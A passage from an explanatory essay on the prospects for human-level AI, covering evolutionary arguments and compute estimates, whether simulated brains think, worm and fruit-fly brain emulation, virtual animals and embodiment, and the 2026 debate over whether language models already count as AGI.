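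They also give three reasons for caution. One is that the abilities of these animals may not scale up. An octopus might solve problems by a method that evolution could never extend to algebra, just as a chess program can beat any person at chess and be almost useless as a starting point for anything else. If so, how easily the method evolved matters little for AI.

Another possibility is that the luck came earlier, in the worm that was the common ancestor of all these animals. Eyes, for example, evolved in many lineages and differ greatly, but all use proteins called opsins, which the common ancestor already had. Some obscure feature of that worm's cells might likewise have made large brains possible later, and that feature might have been extremely unlikely to evolve.

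Neurons are the obvious candidate for a step in the evolution of intelligence that needed a lot of luck, and in 2012 Shulman and Bostrom wrote that nervous systems had evolved only once. But the nerve cells of comb jellies appear to have evolved separately, which suggests that neurons may not have needed much luck. Comb jellies have no brain, however, so their example does not show that their kind of neuron could have led to one.

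The remaining problem is that no other lineage has reached the human level. If the step from a crow's abilities to ours were easy, one might expect several species to have taken it. Shulman and Bostrom reply that the first species to take it may prevent others from following. Humans have driven many species extinct, including, they say, all the other hominids, and have become the dominant tool-user. Observers would then usually find no other species at their level, even if the step was easy. This would explain the lack of other examples, but it is not evidence that the step was easy.

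In slides on the same subject, Shulman lists three explanations that fit the facts about animals. Human-level intelligence may evolve fairly easily from a flatworm-like ancestor, it may be a hard step from the level of a chimpanzee or crow, or the ancestor's brain may have had a rare design that was unusually easy to extend. If the last step is hard, machines might reach the level of a crow and then stop improving. If the ancestor had a rare design, engineers would face the difficulty at the beginning and might progress quickly once they found a design that worked.

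### What the timing suggests

The timing of evolution is another clue that remains useful despite the selection effect. The physicist Brandon Carter noticed that intelligence took about 4 billion years to evolve on Earth, which is close to the total time the planet can support life. The typical time for intelligence to evolve has no obvious connection to the lifetime of a star, so it could easily be far shorter or far longer. If it were far shorter, we would expect intelligence to have appeared much earlier. Carter concluded that it is probably far longer, so most planets like ours never produce intelligent life.

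The economist Robin Hanson used an example to show what such luck would look like. People each have one hour to pick five locks by trial and error, and we hear only about those who succeed. Some of the locks would normally take far more than an hour, but in the successful attempts all the hard locks take about the same time, perhaps 15 or 20 minutes each. This is true even of a lock that would take a million years on average.

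The time left over at the end tends to be about as long as the time between hard locks. So a long gap at the end suggests that there were only a few. In the simplest model, if a planet is habitable for a time $T$ and intelligence requires $n$ hard steps in order, then among the planets that succeed, the share that finish by time $t$ is

$$\left(\frac{t}{T}\right)^n$$

Suppose Earth is habitable for 5.5 billion years and 1.1 billion were left when humans appeared, so that $t/T$ is 0.8. With three hard steps, about half of the successful planets would finish this early. With seven, 21% would, the figure Hanson reached. With 20, about 1% would, and with 100, about one in five billion. A history with hundreds of lucky steps is therefore very unlikely.

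The model also implies that hard steps are spread fairly evenly over a planet's history. The human and chimpanzee lineages separated about 6 million years ago, about a thousandth of the habitable period, so it is very unlikely that more than one hard step has happened since. One is still possible, and it might be the step that AI researchers have to match. But the hard steps might also include the origin of life or of complex cells, which researchers would not have to repeat.

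Shulman and Bostrom point out a kind of bad luck that this method would miss. Suppose nervous systems evolve quickly on most planets, but nearly always with a design that can't develop into a human-level brain and that then fills every niche a better design might have used. Intelligence would be very rare, but its timing would look normal on the few planets where it arose.

### The cost of running evolution again

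Even if evolution did not need much luck, copying it would take an enormous amount of computation. Shulman and Bostrom estimate how much it would take to simulate every nervous system over a billion years of evolution, with the whole simulation finishing in one year:

- **Neurons.** There are about 10<sup>19</sup> insects alive at a time. If each has as many neurons as a fruit fly, roughly 10<sup>5</sup>, that makes 10<sup>24</sup>. They multiply this by ten to cover all other animals, which gives 10<sup>25</sup>.
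- **Operations per neuron.** A very simple model of a neuron takes about 1,000 operations for each second of the neuron's life. The most detailed models they consider take up to about 10<sup>10</sup>. Models that treat groups of neurons as single units could bring the cost down to about one operation per neuron.
- **Speed.** Fitting a billion years into one year means running 10<sup>9</sup> times faster than life.

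Multiplying these together gives the speed that the computer would need, in operations per second:

$$10^{25} \times 1 \times 10^{9} = 10^{34} \quad \text{to} \quad 10^{25} \times 10^{10} \times 10^{9} = 10^{44}$$

The paper gives the range as 10<sup>31</sup> to 10<sup>44</sup>. The upper figure follows from the paper's inputs, but the lower one appears to be a thousand times too small. It would be correct only if simulating a neuron took just a thousandth of an operation per second.

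The correction strengthens the paper's conclusion that even another century of progress in computer hardware would not be enough. The fastest supercomputer of the time could perform 10<sup>16</sup> operations per second, and ordinary computers were becoming ten times faster every 6.7 years. At that rate, supercomputers would reach about 10<sup>31</sup> operations per second after a century. That roughly matches the printed lower figure but is a thousand times short of the corrected one, 10<sup>34</sup>.

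A year has about 3 × 10<sup>7</sup> seconds, so the whole simulation would take between 3 × 10<sup>41</sup> and 3 × 10<sup>51</sup> operations. A slower computer would need the same number of operations but take longer. Epoch AI estimates that the world's working AI chips at the end of 2025 were equivalent to about 16 million of Nvidia's H100 processors. An H100 can do roughly 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second, so all of these chips together, running at full speed, would need about 600 billion years to run the version that takes the fewest operations.

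Engineers would not have to repeat all of this, because evolution was not directed at producing intelligence. Much of it involved other things, such as immune systems and parasites adapting to each other, and mutations that had always been fatal kept recurring. In a dangerous environment, a clever animal may die before its cleverness is of any use. Engineers could select directly for problem-solving and set tests that gradually become harder. Shulman and Bostrom say that such shortcuts might reduce the computation required by 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude, and that they have no good way to tell which.

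The simulation could also need more computing power than estimated. The estimate leaves out the animals' bodies and surroundings, which would take an infeasible amount of computing to simulate in full physical detail, although a simple artificial world might work just as well. And if intelligence needed great luck to evolve, simulating one planet would not be enough.

### Why language models are so much cheaper

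AI companies have built their current models with far less computation. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than 10<sup>26</sup> operations to train, as Anthropic's chief science officer Kaplan disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). According to *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, this includes reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model practises tasks and earns rewards. A reply to the post notes that Kaplan's disclosure covers only most of the models, so the largest may have used more.

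Even the least demanding simulation of evolution would take about 3 × 10<sup>15</sup> times as many operations as training the model. This comparison somewhat overstates the gap, because the estimate for evolution includes every animal that failed, while the figure for the model leaves out earlier models and failed experiments. But even if including those multiplied the model's operations by a million, the simulation would still take three billion times as many.

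Language models learn largely from text that people wrote, so we can't conclude that intelligence is 10<sup>15</sup> times easier to produce than evolution made it look. In the first stage of training, a model gets better at predicting text, which Kaplan describes as an ability to compress the information in it. That text already contains language, arithmetic, scientific theories and many worked examples of people solving problems. Evolution had to produce the brains that wrote it, starting from animals with hardly any brains. The figure of 10<sup>26</sup> is therefore the computation needed to train such a model when human knowledge is already available, and nobody knows how much would be needed without that knowledge.

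Engineers do have that knowledge, however, and the argument from difficulty doesn't depend on their doing without it. On that argument, text is one of their advantages over evolution, along with foresight and electric power. Better methods are another advantage. According to *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs*, a Chinese news report from IT之家, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish attributes much of the recent improvement in AI to better algorithms, not just more computation.

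People depend on inherited knowledge too. Moravec suspected that modern humans might not be the most intelligent animals individually, and that they owed their power mainly to culture. No one works out language, arithmetic and physics alone. A fair comparison between a person and a language model would therefore have to account for what each learned from others, and the model was trained on far more text than any person could read.

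## Whether a simulated brain or creature could be intelligent

Shulman and Bostrom's plan to rerun evolution on a computer assumes that a simulated animal could be intelligent. Some philosophers deny this. They accept that a computer could simulate a nervous system in great detail, but say that simulating a process is not the same as carrying it out.

### Storms, sums and payments

In *Can Computers Think?*, Searle says nobody expects a simulated storm to leave them wet or a simulated fire to burn the house down. He finds it just as odd to expect a computer simulation of mental processes to have mental processes. The comparison doesn't depend on the Chinese room argument, because it concerns simulations in general and not the meaning of symbols.

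The usual reply is that simulating some activities means actually doing them. If a computer simulates a pocket calculator multiplying 17 by 6, it gets 102, and it has multiplied the numbers just as a real calculator would. Similarly, a simulated chess player that checkmates its opponent has won the game.

A storm is defined by its physical effects, and a program can calculate where rain would fall without producing any water. But any process that reliably gets the right product from two numbers is multiplication. Many things involve both physical effects and calculation. A simulated heart pumps no blood, but a pacemaker's main job is to work out when the heart needs a pulse, so a simulated pacemaker with a battery and a wire to the heart could work as well as a real one.

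Searle also mentions simulations of the flow of money in the British economy. A simulated payment doesn't settle a debt, but most real payments are also just changes to numbers in computers. The bank's numbers settle debts because people act on them. The simulated payment lacks a connection to those people, not some special material.

Simulating intelligence seems to be much more like simulating multiplication, which produces real answers, than like simulating a storm, which gets nothing wet. If a simulated engineer designs a bridge, real builders can use the design, and if a simulated mathematician proves a theorem, the proof is valid. It would be strange to say that the engineer only simulated designing when the design is real. A simulated brain does need a connection to the physical world to achieve goals there, such as a robot to fetch a cup of tea.

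Simulating a brain might not produce consciousness, just as simulating a storm doesn't produce rain. *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?* (Campero, Shiller and colleagues, 2025) reviews 14 objections to digital consciousness, including one from integrated information theory. According to this theory, consciousness depends on a system's physical causal structure, which the theory measures with a number called Φ (phi). In one example, three circuits, each with three on-off units, count signals and respond to the eighth. They do the same job, but their units affect each other in different ways. Two of the circuits have different causal structures, and the third has a Φ of zero because it splits into separate parts.

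On this theory, a simulated brain could have all the abilities of the original but none of its experiences. The theory is controversial, and in 2023 more than 100 researchers signed a letter calling it pseudoscience. But it is at least consistent, so someone can accept that simulated intelligence is real and still deny that simulated pain is.

### Which object would be the thinker

If a computer produced thought, something would have to be doing the thinking. Olson (2019), in *The Metaphysics of Artificial Intelligence*, argues that philosophers have hardly discussed what that thing would be. Olson uses "intelligence" to mean mental life in general, including consciousness, but the same question applies to problem-solving.

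The obvious candidate for the thinker is the computer hardware itself. Olson thinks this is the best answer, but it has odd consequences. A computer that ran an intelligent program for an hour would be intelligent only for that hour. Copying its data to another computer would not move the thinker there, because copying data does not move hardware. It is also hard to say which parts of the computer belong to the thinker. The keyboard presumably does not. But if only the circuits directly involved in a mental activity count, and seeing and remembering use different circuits, then nothing both sees and remembers.

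Another answer is that the thinker is the program. A program in the ordinary sense is a list of instructions, which exists before anyone runs it and can run on many computers at once. If running it on two computers produced a happy thinker on one and an unhappy thinker on the other, the same program would be both happy and unhappy. Alternatively, the thinker could be one particular run of the program, which is a large collection of electronic events. Olson objects that this is like saying that dances dance, because events happen to objects.

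A creature in a virtual world is another candidate for the thing that is intelligent. Suppose one computer simulates two mice racing for a piece of cheese, and one mouse wins while the other loses. The computer has not both won and lost the race, so it seems natural to attribute the win and the loss to the mice. But a virtual mouse has no matter of its own. It is a pattern in the computer's memory, and the computer may store it in different places from one moment to the next, so it faces much the same objection as a run of a program.

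These questions matter a great deal for consciousness, because it could matter whether a computer contains one being that suffers, or two, or none. They matter much less for intelligence, because Legg and Hutter's formula can be applied to any rule for choosing actions, and each mouse has one. People can disagree about whether Deep Blue's hardware or its program beat the world champion at chess without disagreeing about how well it played.

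Olson considers a relaxed attitude of this kind, which treats many overlapping objects as equally good candidates for the thing that thinks. He objects that it suggests there are no real facts about what thinks, only more or less useful ways of talking. This objection is weaker when applied to abilities, because it is a fact that a system reliably finds the cheese, wherever we draw its boundaries.

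### Why a map of the worm's neurons was not enough

Philosophers can suppose that someone has simulated a brain accurately, but doing so has proved very hard. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes an emulation, which must reproduce the processes behind a brain's behaviour, from a simulation, which need only match the behaviour. The report gives the example of a language model trained on someone's diary. The model might imitate the person's style very well, but if asked about a childhood memory that is not in the diary, it would probably make one up. An emulation of the person's brain would either find the memory or report that it was missing.

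The roundworm *C. elegans*, with its 302 neurons, is the obvious animal to begin with, but nobody has yet reproduced its full range of behaviour. The connectome turned out to leave out a lot of what a simulation needs:

- **Strengths.** The map shows which neurons connect, but not how much each connection affects the neuron that receives the signal. Researchers have measured the electrical properties of only a few of the worm's neurons, most of which seem to use gradual changes in voltage instead of spikes.
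- **Chemical signals.** The worm has more than 300 neuropeptides, small molecules that can carry signals between neurons that have no direct connection. In 2023 Francesco Randi and colleagues used light to activate neurons one at a time and recorded how others responded, for 23,433 pairs of neurons. The signals often took different routes from those that the wiring suggested.
- **Variation.** As many as 40 to 50% of the connections can differ between two worms of the same age and sex. The worms still behave in much the same way, so many of these details may not matter, but the map does not show which ones.

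OpenWorm, a project that began in 2011, produced a simulated worm that can crawl. But in the version its developers described in 2018, signals went only from the neurons to the body, so the neurons could not respond to what happened to the body.

BAAIWorm, which Zhao and colleagues published in 2024, closes this loop. It has 136 detailed neurons and a soft body with 96 muscles, and it zigzags towards food as real worms do. When the researchers removed the connections between its neurons, it had trouble moving forwards, so its movement depends on the network. But the wiring was not enough by itself, and the researchers also had to adjust the connections until the activity of the simulated neurons matched recordings from real worms. The model has only this one behaviour, whereas real worms also learn, sleep and search for mates.

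Another approach is to ignore the biology and train an artificial network to predict the worm's neural activity from recordings. With data from 284 worms, Simeon and colleagues could predict up to about 20 seconds ahead. They estimated that predicting about two minutes ahead would take recordings from roughly 8,400 worms.

The worm is therefore good evidence that a wiring diagram does not fully describe a nervous system. Researchers still lack most of the measurements they would need to find out whether a computer could do what the worm does, so the worm is not evidence that this is impossible.

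### A model of the whole fly brain

The fruit fly's brain has more than 400 times as many neurons as the worm's whole nervous system, but its wiring has been more informative. Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024), in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, turned the FlyWire connectome into a working model of 127,400 neurons. Each neuron follows the same two equations:

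$$\frac{dv}{dt} = \frac{g - (v - V_{\text{rest}})}{T} \qquad\qquad \frac{dg}{dt} = -\frac{g}{\tau}$$

Here $v$ is the neuron's voltage, $V_{\text{rest}}$ is its resting voltage of −52 millivolts, and $g$ is its recent input from other neurons. The voltage moves towards a level set by the input, at a speed that depends on $T$ (20 milliseconds). The input fades at a speed that depends on $\tau$ (5 milliseconds). Without input, the voltage leaks back to $V_{\text{rest}}$.

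If the voltage reaches −45 millivolts, the neuron fires and its voltage resets. After 1.8 milliseconds, $g$ changes in every neuron it connects to, by 0.275 millivolts per synapse (point of contact) between the two. The change is positive if the firing neuron is excitatory and negative if it is inhibitory. With these numbers, a single spike can make a resting neuron fire only if it arrives through at least about 160 synapses. If there are fewer, several spikes have to add up.

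The researchers chose only one number freely, the effect of one synapse (0.275 millivolts). They took the rest from earlier studies, so they had little opportunity to adjust the model until it gave the right answers.

In one test, researchers activated the model's sugar-sensing neurons and watched a motor neuron that helps extend the proboscis, the fly's feeding tube. The motor neuron fired in every run, but in only 1 of 100 runs when they randomly shuffled the strengths of the connections. The response therefore depended on the fly's actual wiring and not just on the network's size.

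They also tested the model against living flies by using light to activate 106 types of neuron and checking whether the flies extended the proboscis. The model predicted that 11 types would cause extension, and 10 of them did. It predicted that the other 95 would not, but 4 of them did. The model was therefore right about 95% of the types, but this figure is less impressive than it sounds because most types did not cause extension. Predicting that none would do so would have been right for 92 of the 106, or 87%.

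Of the 164 predictions the team could test, 91% agreed with the experiments. Excluding the predictions about the 106 types of neuron, the figure was 84%, which is probably a better guide to how good the model is.

The model's most impressive predictions were unexpected. Earlier work had suggested that a little-understood group of taste neurons attracts flies to low levels of salt. The model correctly predicted that these neurons would instead discourage feeding, but not enough to stop a fly from responding to very strong sugar.

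The model leaves out the shapes of neurons, direct electrical connections, long-range neuropeptides and internal states such as hunger. It also assumes that every neuron is silent until something activates it. Some of its mistakes seem to come from these simplifications. A type of neuron called Phantom makes real flies extend the proboscis, perhaps by quieting a second neuron that normally suppresses this response. In the model, the second neuron is already silent, so quieting it changes nothing. Another type, Usnea, appears to rely on neuropeptides, and the model did not predict its role in feeding.

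Cao argues that the chemistry of neurons makes them very hard to replace. The model has almost none of that chemistry, yet it predicted most of what the team tested, so a greatly simplified model can reproduce some behaviour. But sticking out a proboscis at the taste of sugar is close to a reflex. The model's connections never change, so it cannot learn from experience, and learning is a large part of intelligence.

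### Giving the fly a body

In March 2026 Eon Systems, the company where Shiu now works, announced that it had connected this brain model to a simulated body. Futurism's *Researchers Upload Fly's Brain to Matrix, Let It Control Virtual Body* describes a video in which the virtual fly stretches its legs, rubs its front feet together and drinks from a bowl. One of Eon's founders called it the first embodied emulation of a whole brain to produce several behaviours. But according to The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly*, Eon had released only the code for the brain model, not the new part that linked it to the body.

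The FlyWire map covers the fly's brain but not its nerve cord, which contains the motor neurons for the legs. According to Cuarto Poder's *Un experimento revolucionario*, a Mexican newspaper report, Eon's system instead matches signals from the brain to movement patterns in the body model. If the brain's signal only selects a ready-made way of walking, the simulated fly's walking does not show that the copied brain can coordinate six legs.

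Brunton, Abe, Hu and Tuthill (2026), in *The digital sphinx*, showed that a realistic virtual animal can be misleading. They gave a simulated fly body the connectome of a worm, which has no legs. The worm's network received signals from the fly's senses, and an artificial neural network learned by trial and error to turn the output of the worm's motor neurons into leg movements. The simulated fly walked very much like a real one. The researchers call this result biologically meaningless because the trained network could compensate for a completely unsuitable brain.

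A realistic walk is therefore weak evidence that a model works the way the animal does. The same is true of the walking in *Whole-Brain Connectomic Graph Model Enables Whole-Body Locomotion Control in Fruit Fly* (2026), which builds the fly's connectome into the controller of a walking body. Scrambling the wiring to see whether the behaviour disappears, as Shiu's team did, is a more convincing test.

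A newer connectome, of a male fly, includes the nerve cord and has about 166,000 neurons. It inspired a wave of online videos in September 2026 in which fly brains seemed to play *Doom*, *Minecraft* and the rhythm game *Beat Saber*. In *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, the neuroscientist Mineault (2026) checked the code where he could find it and concluded that most of these demonstrations lacked a full loop from the senses to movement. The *Beat Saber* fly had practised a single track and made little use of what it saw. *The cyborg fly* (2026), a more careful study that used maps of both brain and nerve cord, found that reflexes survived when engineered parts moved the body, but coordination needed stand-ins.

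Worm and fly models are more limited evidence for substrate independence than Park (2026) suggests in *Position*. The paper cites them as strong support, arguing that copying an animal's structure into a machine produces behaviour much like the animal's. Shiu's model supports this claim for a few simple circuits, but in the embodied models it is often unclear how much of the behaviour comes from the copied structure and how much from the parts that engineers added.

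### How far away a human brain is

Nobody has a complete wiring diagram for any mammal. Zanichelli and colleagues report that the largest densely mapped piece of mouse brain is a cubic millimetre of visual cortex, about 0.2% of the brain. It contains around 120,000 neurons and 523 million synapses. Eon said in March 2026 that it planned to emulate a mouse's entire brain, with 70 million neurons, within two years. Copying a real mouse's wiring would first require mapping nearly 600 times as many neurons as that cubic millimetre contains.

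Computers can already simulate networks of this size without copying a particular brain. In November 2025, researchers from the Allen Institute in Seattle and several Japanese institutions announced a simulation of the whole mouse cortex on the supercomputer Fugaku. It had about 9 million neurons and 26 billion synapses, and took around half a minute to simulate one second of activity. But the researchers used statistical rules to fill in the wiring, and the simulated cortex had no body and no task to perform, so it provides no evidence about whether a simulated mouse would be intelligent.

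The largest mapped piece of human brain is about a cubic millimetre, or 0.00007% of the whole. People have fully checked only 104 of its roughly 16,000 identified cells. Recent projects on young zebrafish cost about $100 per neuron. At that price, mapping all 86 billion neurons in a human brain would cost $8.6 trillion, and human neurons are larger and harder to trace. Storing the images would take at least 2 zettabytes, or 2 billion terabytes.

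Computing power is a smaller problem, at least for simple models. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that simulating one mouse neuron in real time takes between 0.3 and 4 million operations per second and 15 to 30 kilobytes of memory. If human neurons needed the same, a human brain would take

$$86 \times 10^{9} \times (0.3\ \text{to}\ 4) \times 10^{6} \approx 3 \times 10^{16}\ \text{to}\ 3 \times 10^{17}\ \text{operations per second}$$

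$$86 \times 10^{9} \times (15\ \text{to}\ 30)\ \text{kilobytes} \approx 1.3\ \text{to}\ 2.6\ \text{petabytes of memory}$$

A few hundred of Nvidia's H100 processors could in theory do the arithmetic. The memory would require 4,500 to 9,000 newer chips with 288 gigabytes each, still fewer than many AI data centres have. The real figures would be higher, because human neurons tend to have more connections and the chips would spend much of their time exchanging data. They would be far higher if a faithful copy had to include the chemistry that Cao describes.

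The more basic problem is that a map of the brain does not show how each neuron behaves. Learning that requires recordings from living animals, and nobody has recorded more than 90% of any animal's neurons at once. The best recordings cover about 80% of a young zebrafish's brain, half of a worm's nervous system and 1% of a mouse's brain. Zanichelli and colleagues doubt that anyone will be able to record a whole mammal's brain in this detail in the foreseeable future. Nobody has yet learned how to infer a neuron's behaviour from its structure and molecules, but they hope that scientists can do so by studying small animals and then apply the method to larger brains.

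So human brain emulation is a long way off, unless AI greatly speeds up the work. Chalmers allowed centuries for it in his emulation argument, and these results don't show that it is impossible. But they give little reason to expect the first human-level AI to be a copy of a brain.

### Virtual animals that are not copies

An artificial network can also control a virtual animal without copying any brain. In 2020 Josh Merel, Bence Ölveczky and colleagues built a virtual rat with a realistic skeleton and trained one network to control it in four tasks. The rat learned to jump over gaps, search a maze for rewards, climb out of a hilly bowl, and tap a ball twice with the right delay between taps. The rat saw through a virtual camera and learned by trial and error, with rewards for success.

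In 2024 Diego Aldarondo, Ölveczky and colleagues trained a virtual rat to imitate the recorded movements of real ones. They then compared the activity of its neural network with recordings from two regions of the real rats' brains that help control movement. The network's activity predicted activity in these regions better than any measurement of the real rats' movements did.

Unlike judging whether a walk looks realistic, this check compares what happens inside the two systems as well as what they do. The result suggests that an artificial network and a brain can reach partly similar solutions when controlling similar bodies. But a good prediction doesn't establish that the two work in the same way, and imitating a rat's movements doesn't require deciding where to go.

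Google DeepMind's SIMA 2, announced in November 2025, is a much more general agent. It plays three-dimensional video games by looking at the screen and using a virtual keyboard and mouse, without access to the game's code. It is built around Gemini, DeepMind's language model, and learned partly from recordings of people playing. When a user told it to go to the house the colour of a ripe tomato, it inferred that this meant the red house and walked there.

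The first SIMA, from 2024, completed 31% of a set of complex tasks, compared with 71% for people. SIMA 2 roughly doubled the first version's score. DeepMind also tested SIMA 2 in games it had not trained on, including the Viking survival game *ASKA* and a research version of *Minecraft*. It did better in these than the first SIMA, though not as well as in familiar games. It could also follow instructions in worlds that another DeepMind model, Genie 3, had just generated from a text description or a picture.

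These tests count against the idea that SIMA 2 had only memorised its training games. A newly generated world has a layout that no player has seen, so the agent has to apply what it has learned to new surroundings. The worlds still share many features with ordinary games, such as doors, trees and a walking character. DeepMind also acknowledged that SIMA 2 struggled with long, multi-step tasks and precise movements, and remembered only its recent actions.

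SIMA 2 also learned new skills without further examples from people. Gemini suggested tasks and judged how well the agent had done them, and the agent trained on its own attempts. This is some degree of intelligence, because the agent really has worked out how to get wood, even though the trees it chops down are simulated.

### Whether intelligence needs a body

Many researchers think intelligence depends on having a body. Brunton and Tuthill's team, for instance, holds that animal intelligence comes from the interaction between the nervous system and the body, not only from computation in the brain. There is good evidence for this in animals. An octopus's arm works out many details of its own movements, and a bee can count shapes with very little neural machinery by flying past them one at a time. A model of the brain alone would miss part of how these animals solve problems.

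The claim that nothing can be intelligent without a body is much stronger. People who lose almost all movement can remain as intelligent as before. The French journalist Jean-Dominique Bauby, paralysed by a stroke, dictated a book by blinking one eye. A defender of the claim can reply that Bauby had already learned about the world through a working body, and that a mind that never had one could not develop.

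Language models are a harder case for that reply, because they learn from text and images and can still solve difficult mathematical problems. They may depend on bodies indirectly, since people with bodies wrote the text they learn from. But that would not mean that every intelligent system needs its own body.

SIMA 2 gives some evidence that knowledge gained without a body can help control one. Much of its advantage over the first SIMA seems to come from Gemini, which learned most of what it knows without acting in any world. But Gemini needed extra training in games before it could play them well, so reading about the world was not a full substitute for acting in it. SIMA 2 also differs from the first SIMA in other ways, so comparing the two doesn't isolate Gemini's effect.

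Even if intelligence needs a body, the body might not have to be physical. A body gives an animal senses, ways to act, and feedback on its actions, and a virtual body gives a program the same things. If a virtual rat misjudges a jump across a gap, it falls in, and the neural network controlling it can learn from the mistake.

Skills learned in a virtual world can work in the physical one. In 2020 Joonho Lee, Marco Hutter and colleagues trained a network to control a four-legged robot entirely in simulation, where the ground was always hard. Without further training, the network then controlled a real robot as it walked through mud, snow, thick vegetation and a running stream. This result weakens the objection that virtual worlds are too simple, and that what a creature learns in one may not work anywhere else.

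Current physics engines can simulate walking fairly well, but they are much worse at simulating soft materials, crowded kitchens and other people, so a creature that grew up in a virtual world might miss a lot of what children learn. Better simulations might not have these gaps, and an agent could also learn from the real world through cameras and robots.

Some philosophers believe that a mind needs a living body. On one version of this view, which Campero and colleagues include among the objections to digital consciousness, a mind has to belong to a living system that maintains itself. A virtual creature can have a number representing its energy, look for food when the number falls, and vanish when it reaches zero, but it has no metabolism and nothing dies. If feelings depend on metabolism, simulating a creature may not produce them, just as simulating a storm makes nobody wet. For intelligence,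 it is enough that the falling number makes the creature search, remember where it last found food, and try something new when that place is empty.

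## How far AI systems match human performance

In February 2026, Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks, who work in philosophy, computer science and linguistics, argued in *Nature* that AI already has human-level intelligence. A common definition of artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a system that can do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can, and they concluded that large language models meet it.

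### Judging machines as people judge each other

We infer that a colleague understands something from how they talk, act and solve problems. No single observation settles the matter, but the evidence adds up. Chen's team thinks it is only fair to judge machines the same way. *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, a discussion on the philosophy news site Daily Nous, quotes their claim that we credit people with general intelligence "on the basis of much weaker evidence" than language models already provide.

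Chen's team sorts this evidence into three tiers, which Johnson describes in the University of California's account of the argument. The Turing-test level requires only literacy and ordinary conversation. The expert level requires gold-medal results in academic olympiads, PhD-level problem solving in several fields, and competent creative and practical reasoning. The superhuman level requires revolutionary scientific breakthroughs, which very few people ever make. The team judged that the best models had reached the expert level.

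The team also says that a system can have general intelligence without being perfect, mastering every subject, working like a human brain or surpassing people. This answers several familiar objections. One is that models sometimes state falsehoods with confidence, but people have false memories too. Another is that models cannot move around, but Stephen Hawking's physical limitations did not make him less intelligent.

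One objection is that models need far more examples than children do. Chen's team replies that a chess master who took ten years to reach that level plays as well as one who took a year. Elisa Freschi, a philosopher in the Daily Nous discussion, thinks this misses how enormous the difference is, and suspects that a baby recognises patterns whereas a model relies on quantity. The chess comparison is right about current skill, but most definitions of intelligence also include the ability to learn, and the slower master is worse at that.

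Another philosopher, Daniel Story, complains that the definition of intelligence shifts. Chen's team starts from the tasks that humans can do, but when critics ask for tasks that involve moving a body, the team calls this an anthropocentric bias. Story points out that a disembodied alien might be highly intelligent and still fail a definition based on human abilities. The word "almost" in "almost all cognitive tasks" allows some exceptions, but the conclusion then depends on which tasks one leaves out.

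### Whether it matters how a machine produces its answers

In the same discussion, Tim Maudlin argues that good behaviour can't be the definition of intelligence, because the lookup-table machine would behave sensibly without having any. He accepts that we infer intelligence from behaviour, but objects that the inference has to take account of everything else we know. A glance is usually enough to tell that something in a grocer's shop is fruit, but it would not be enough if we knew that many people had spent years making imitation fruit and that the shop might stock it. Similarly, he thinks a good answer from an unaided person is better evidence of intelligence than the same answer from a machine that engineers built to give such answers. He would trust the behaviour of a silicon-based alien more than that of the machine, because the alien would presumably have evolved much as we did.

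Maudlin is right that background knowledge matters. Teachers also discount a good exam answer if the student had a phone. But someone who doubts a machine's intelligence can give it new problems or study how it works, just as someone who suspects an apple is fake can cut it open. The machine's origin is a reason to test it harder, but we can't predict the results from it. Maudlin also says language models prove that an unintelligent system can give mostly good answers without being larger than the universe, which assumes that language models are unintelligent. The lookup table counts as unintelligent because it stores every answer in advance, which a language model has no room to do.

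In *AI and the human mind*, a letter to *Nature*, the pharmacologist Vannacci (2026) argues that only the human mind is a black box, whereas Chen's team treats both people and models as black boxes to be compared by their outputs. Nobody fully understands how brains produce thought, so intelligence is the best available explanation of human behaviour. Engineers built language models and know their operating principle, which is statistical optimisation to predict the next word or part of a word. Vannacci considers this a sufficient explanation of what the models do, and argues that to establish that a machine is intelligent, someone would have to show that its known mechanism could not fully account for its behaviour. In *Intelligenza umana e LLM*, a longer version in Italian, Vannacci adds that a system can be extremely complex without being mysterious.

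No physical system could pass this test once people understood it. By the same reasoning, a complete explanation of the brain would leave no need to call people intelligent. "Predicting the next word" also describes what a model's training rewards, and explains little about how the model does it. Similarly, the fact that natural selection rewards reproduction does not explain how a crow bends a wire into a hook.

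Researchers have worked out a few of the methods that models use. A contributor to *Do LLMs already have human-level intelligence?* (2026), a discussion on the philosophy blog Leiter Reports, mentions "induction heads", parts of a model that find an earlier occurrence of the current word and predict that the same text will follow it again. The method works even on nonsense sequences absent from the training data, so it is hard to describe as repeating stored text. *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (2026) uses the term "mechanistic chauvinism" for dismissing a machine's method only because people do the task differently. It recommends studying mechanisms alongside behaviour, which would also meet Maudlin's demand for more information.

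*Rumors of AGI’s arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, by the computer scientist Walter Quattrociocchi with Capraro and Marcus, makes a better argument, based on how the models reach their answers. It describes an experiment in which people and language models judged how reliable news sources were. They often reached the same verdicts, but when the evidence was thin or conflicting, people tended to hold back, while the models still gave confident answers. Here the difference in process leads to a difference in behaviour, so it is a reason to doubt the models regardless of what they are made of or who built them.

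### Where to set the bar

A reader of Leiter Reports suspects that Chen's team uses a low standard when it suits them. The team does not expect a model to match number theorists at number theory and physicists at physics, because no single person could. The reader objects that no person has a model's memory, data or supply of energy either, and likens the argument to firing a projectile from a huge cannon, comparing its path with a bird's and announcing that "we achieved flight". The reader suggests comparing machines with people who have the same energy and space.

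The cannon is a good comparison for a machine with one spectacular ability, since a cannonball cannot turn, land or look for food. It fits less well if the machine can do most of what people can. It would also be odd for a definition of intelligence to include a limit on energy use, and some models already use less energy per competition problem than a contestant's brain does.

Other critics want a different standard. Quattrociocchi and colleagues say that AGI originally meant flexible, reliable competence in unfamiliar situations, and that recent claims replace this with success on tests. The University of Western Australia's *Why comparisons between AI and human intelligence miss the point* objects to comparing AI with isolated individuals, because human intelligence is largely social and collective. That reasonably describes how people built science and cities, but a machine can match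 a typical person without matching what people achieve collectively.

### What passing the Turing test measured

*Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (Jones and Bergen, 2025) analyses 1,023 games played much as Turing described, with a five-minute limit and both conversations side by side on the interrogator's screen. The participants were 126 psychology students and 158 online workers.

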